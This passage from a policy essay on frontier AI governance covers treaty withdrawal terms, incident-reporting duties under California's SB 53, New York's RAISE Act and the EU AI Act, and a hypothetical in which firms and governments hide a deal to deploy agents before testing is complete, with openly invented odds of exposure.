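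Exit rules affect whether governments join. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment. None set a condition for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most only set out how a dissatisfied member could leave. For an AI agreement, Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out when it would be safe to relax the limits. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice.

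The four-month notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which is about how long members would have to respond if an outsider began to catch up. This is fairly short, since about 72% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had longer notice periods. In a forum that collects reports, notice would also give the other members time to ask why a country was leaving. Country A could give notice on 1 November and be free of its duties on 1 March, the day the agents go into use, but its firms would have to keep reporting until then.

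Leaving an agreement is more dangerous when it has held back a lot of computing power. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* mentions a criticism by the researcher Tom Davidson, who calls these restrained chips "dry tinder". If the rules broke down, developers could quickly use the chips for the research that the rules had prevented. A forum that only collected reports would not create this problem, because joining it would not require anyone to stop using their chips.

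### What national laws could supply

Some governments already collect part of what a forum would need. California's SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report before they deploy a new frontier model.

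SB 53 also covers developers' internal use of their models. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) explains that large developers must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that the law extends whistleblower protection, mainly to employees whose job is to deal with catastrophic risks.

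If Firm A were in California, it could not lawfully claim to be following its framework while skipping the tests the framework required. But the stricter duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the fine is at most $1 million for each violation. A single fine would therefore be less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue, which adds very little to L.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, so several of the 2026 break-ins might not have counted. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which could rule out much of what a ministry did with Firm A's agent. Incident reports and internal risk summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Plural Policy's summary of the bill. An earlier draft, analysed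 by the California State Assembly in July 2025, would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. A forum could learn a good deal about American developers from reports filed in New York and California, if officials were allowed to share them. California's law lets officials share incident reports with the federal government but does not mention foreign governments or international bodies.

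In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. A voluntary code that accompanies the act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. A developer that follows the code also gives the AI Office a detailed safety report before it puts a model on the European market. However, the act does not cover AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it is unclear whether the act applies to a model that its developer never releases.

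A forum could ask each of these offices for the same short extract, covering the frontier systems in internal use, whether their tests were complete, and how many incident reports had arrived late. The offices would need new permission to share this, but developers would have little new work. The larger gap is that these laws require each developer to report on its own models, but not on whether it has agreed a date with a rival or promised to say nothing in return for a government contract.

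### The 1 March deal under a complete design

Suppose that Countries A and B belong to a forum with the following rules, which combine parts of these proposals with the additions above:

- Developers tell their national institute 30 days before they first use a new frontier agent, internally or for a government, and state which tests are unfinished. The institute sends an extract to the forum's staff.
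- An outside evaluator works in each firm and may contact the forum's staff directly.
- Firms and governments register their agreements within 14 days.
- Technical warnings between firms do not count as evidence against the sender, and the first party to confess to a hidden deal escapes punishment.
- The staff publish unanswered questions after 30 days unless three-quarters of the members vote to stop them.
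- A firm that files a false report loses access to advanced chips for a year, and a country that wants to leave gives four months' notice.

The four firms make their deal on 10 January. They must register it by the 24th and report the agents by the 30th. Their promise to warn each other is no longer a reason for secrecy, because the rules protect such warnings. They could keep that promise and drop the rest of the deal.

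If they go ahead, Firm A has to decide what to write on 30 January. It could admit that four months of tests remain. Country A's institute might ignore this under orders, but the extract would still reach the forum's staff, who would ask why the agent was going into use. Firm A could claim that the tests were complete, but its evaluator could then look for the results. Or it could file nothing and hope the evaluator did not notice a new agent running on the firm's computers.

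Invented probabilities show how these checks might add up:

| Check | Chance that it exposes the deal |
|---|---|
| Evaluator in either firm | 15% |
| Whistleblower | 10% |
| Comparison of the two firms' reports | 5% |
| Confidential tip from another government | 5% |
| At least one of these | 31% |

With the earlier values of B and L, and assuming that exposure comes too late to stop the deal, a 31% chance of exposure is enough to deter a party that gains 10, but not one whose gain secrecy has raised to 14. If the offer to spare whoever confesses first adds another 10% chance, the total rises to 38%, which deters that party too. These figures treat the checks as independent, which overstates the chance of exposure, since a firm that misleads its evaluator will probably mislead its staff as well.

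The deal could still go undetected in several ways. For example, Firm A could rewrite its safety framework in January to require only one month of tests, then truthfully report that the tests are complete. California would require it to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, and the forum's staff might notice that Firm B had made the same change in the same month. They could ask about it, but two firms may shorten their tests for the same commercial reasons without speaking to each other. There would then be no secret deal to find, and both firms would still put their agents into use too early.

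The governments could avoid the rules most easily, by classifying both agents as military projects on 11 January. The evaluators would lose access, and any entry in the register would go into the sealed section. Without the evaluators, the chance of exposure in the example falls from 31% to 19%. The members could require each government to publish the number of its sealed agreements and let a security-cleared parliamentary committee read them. A rise from six to seven might prompt the committee to ask about the new agreement. If the committee did not ask, or the government left the agreement out of the count, both agents would probably go into use on 1 March.
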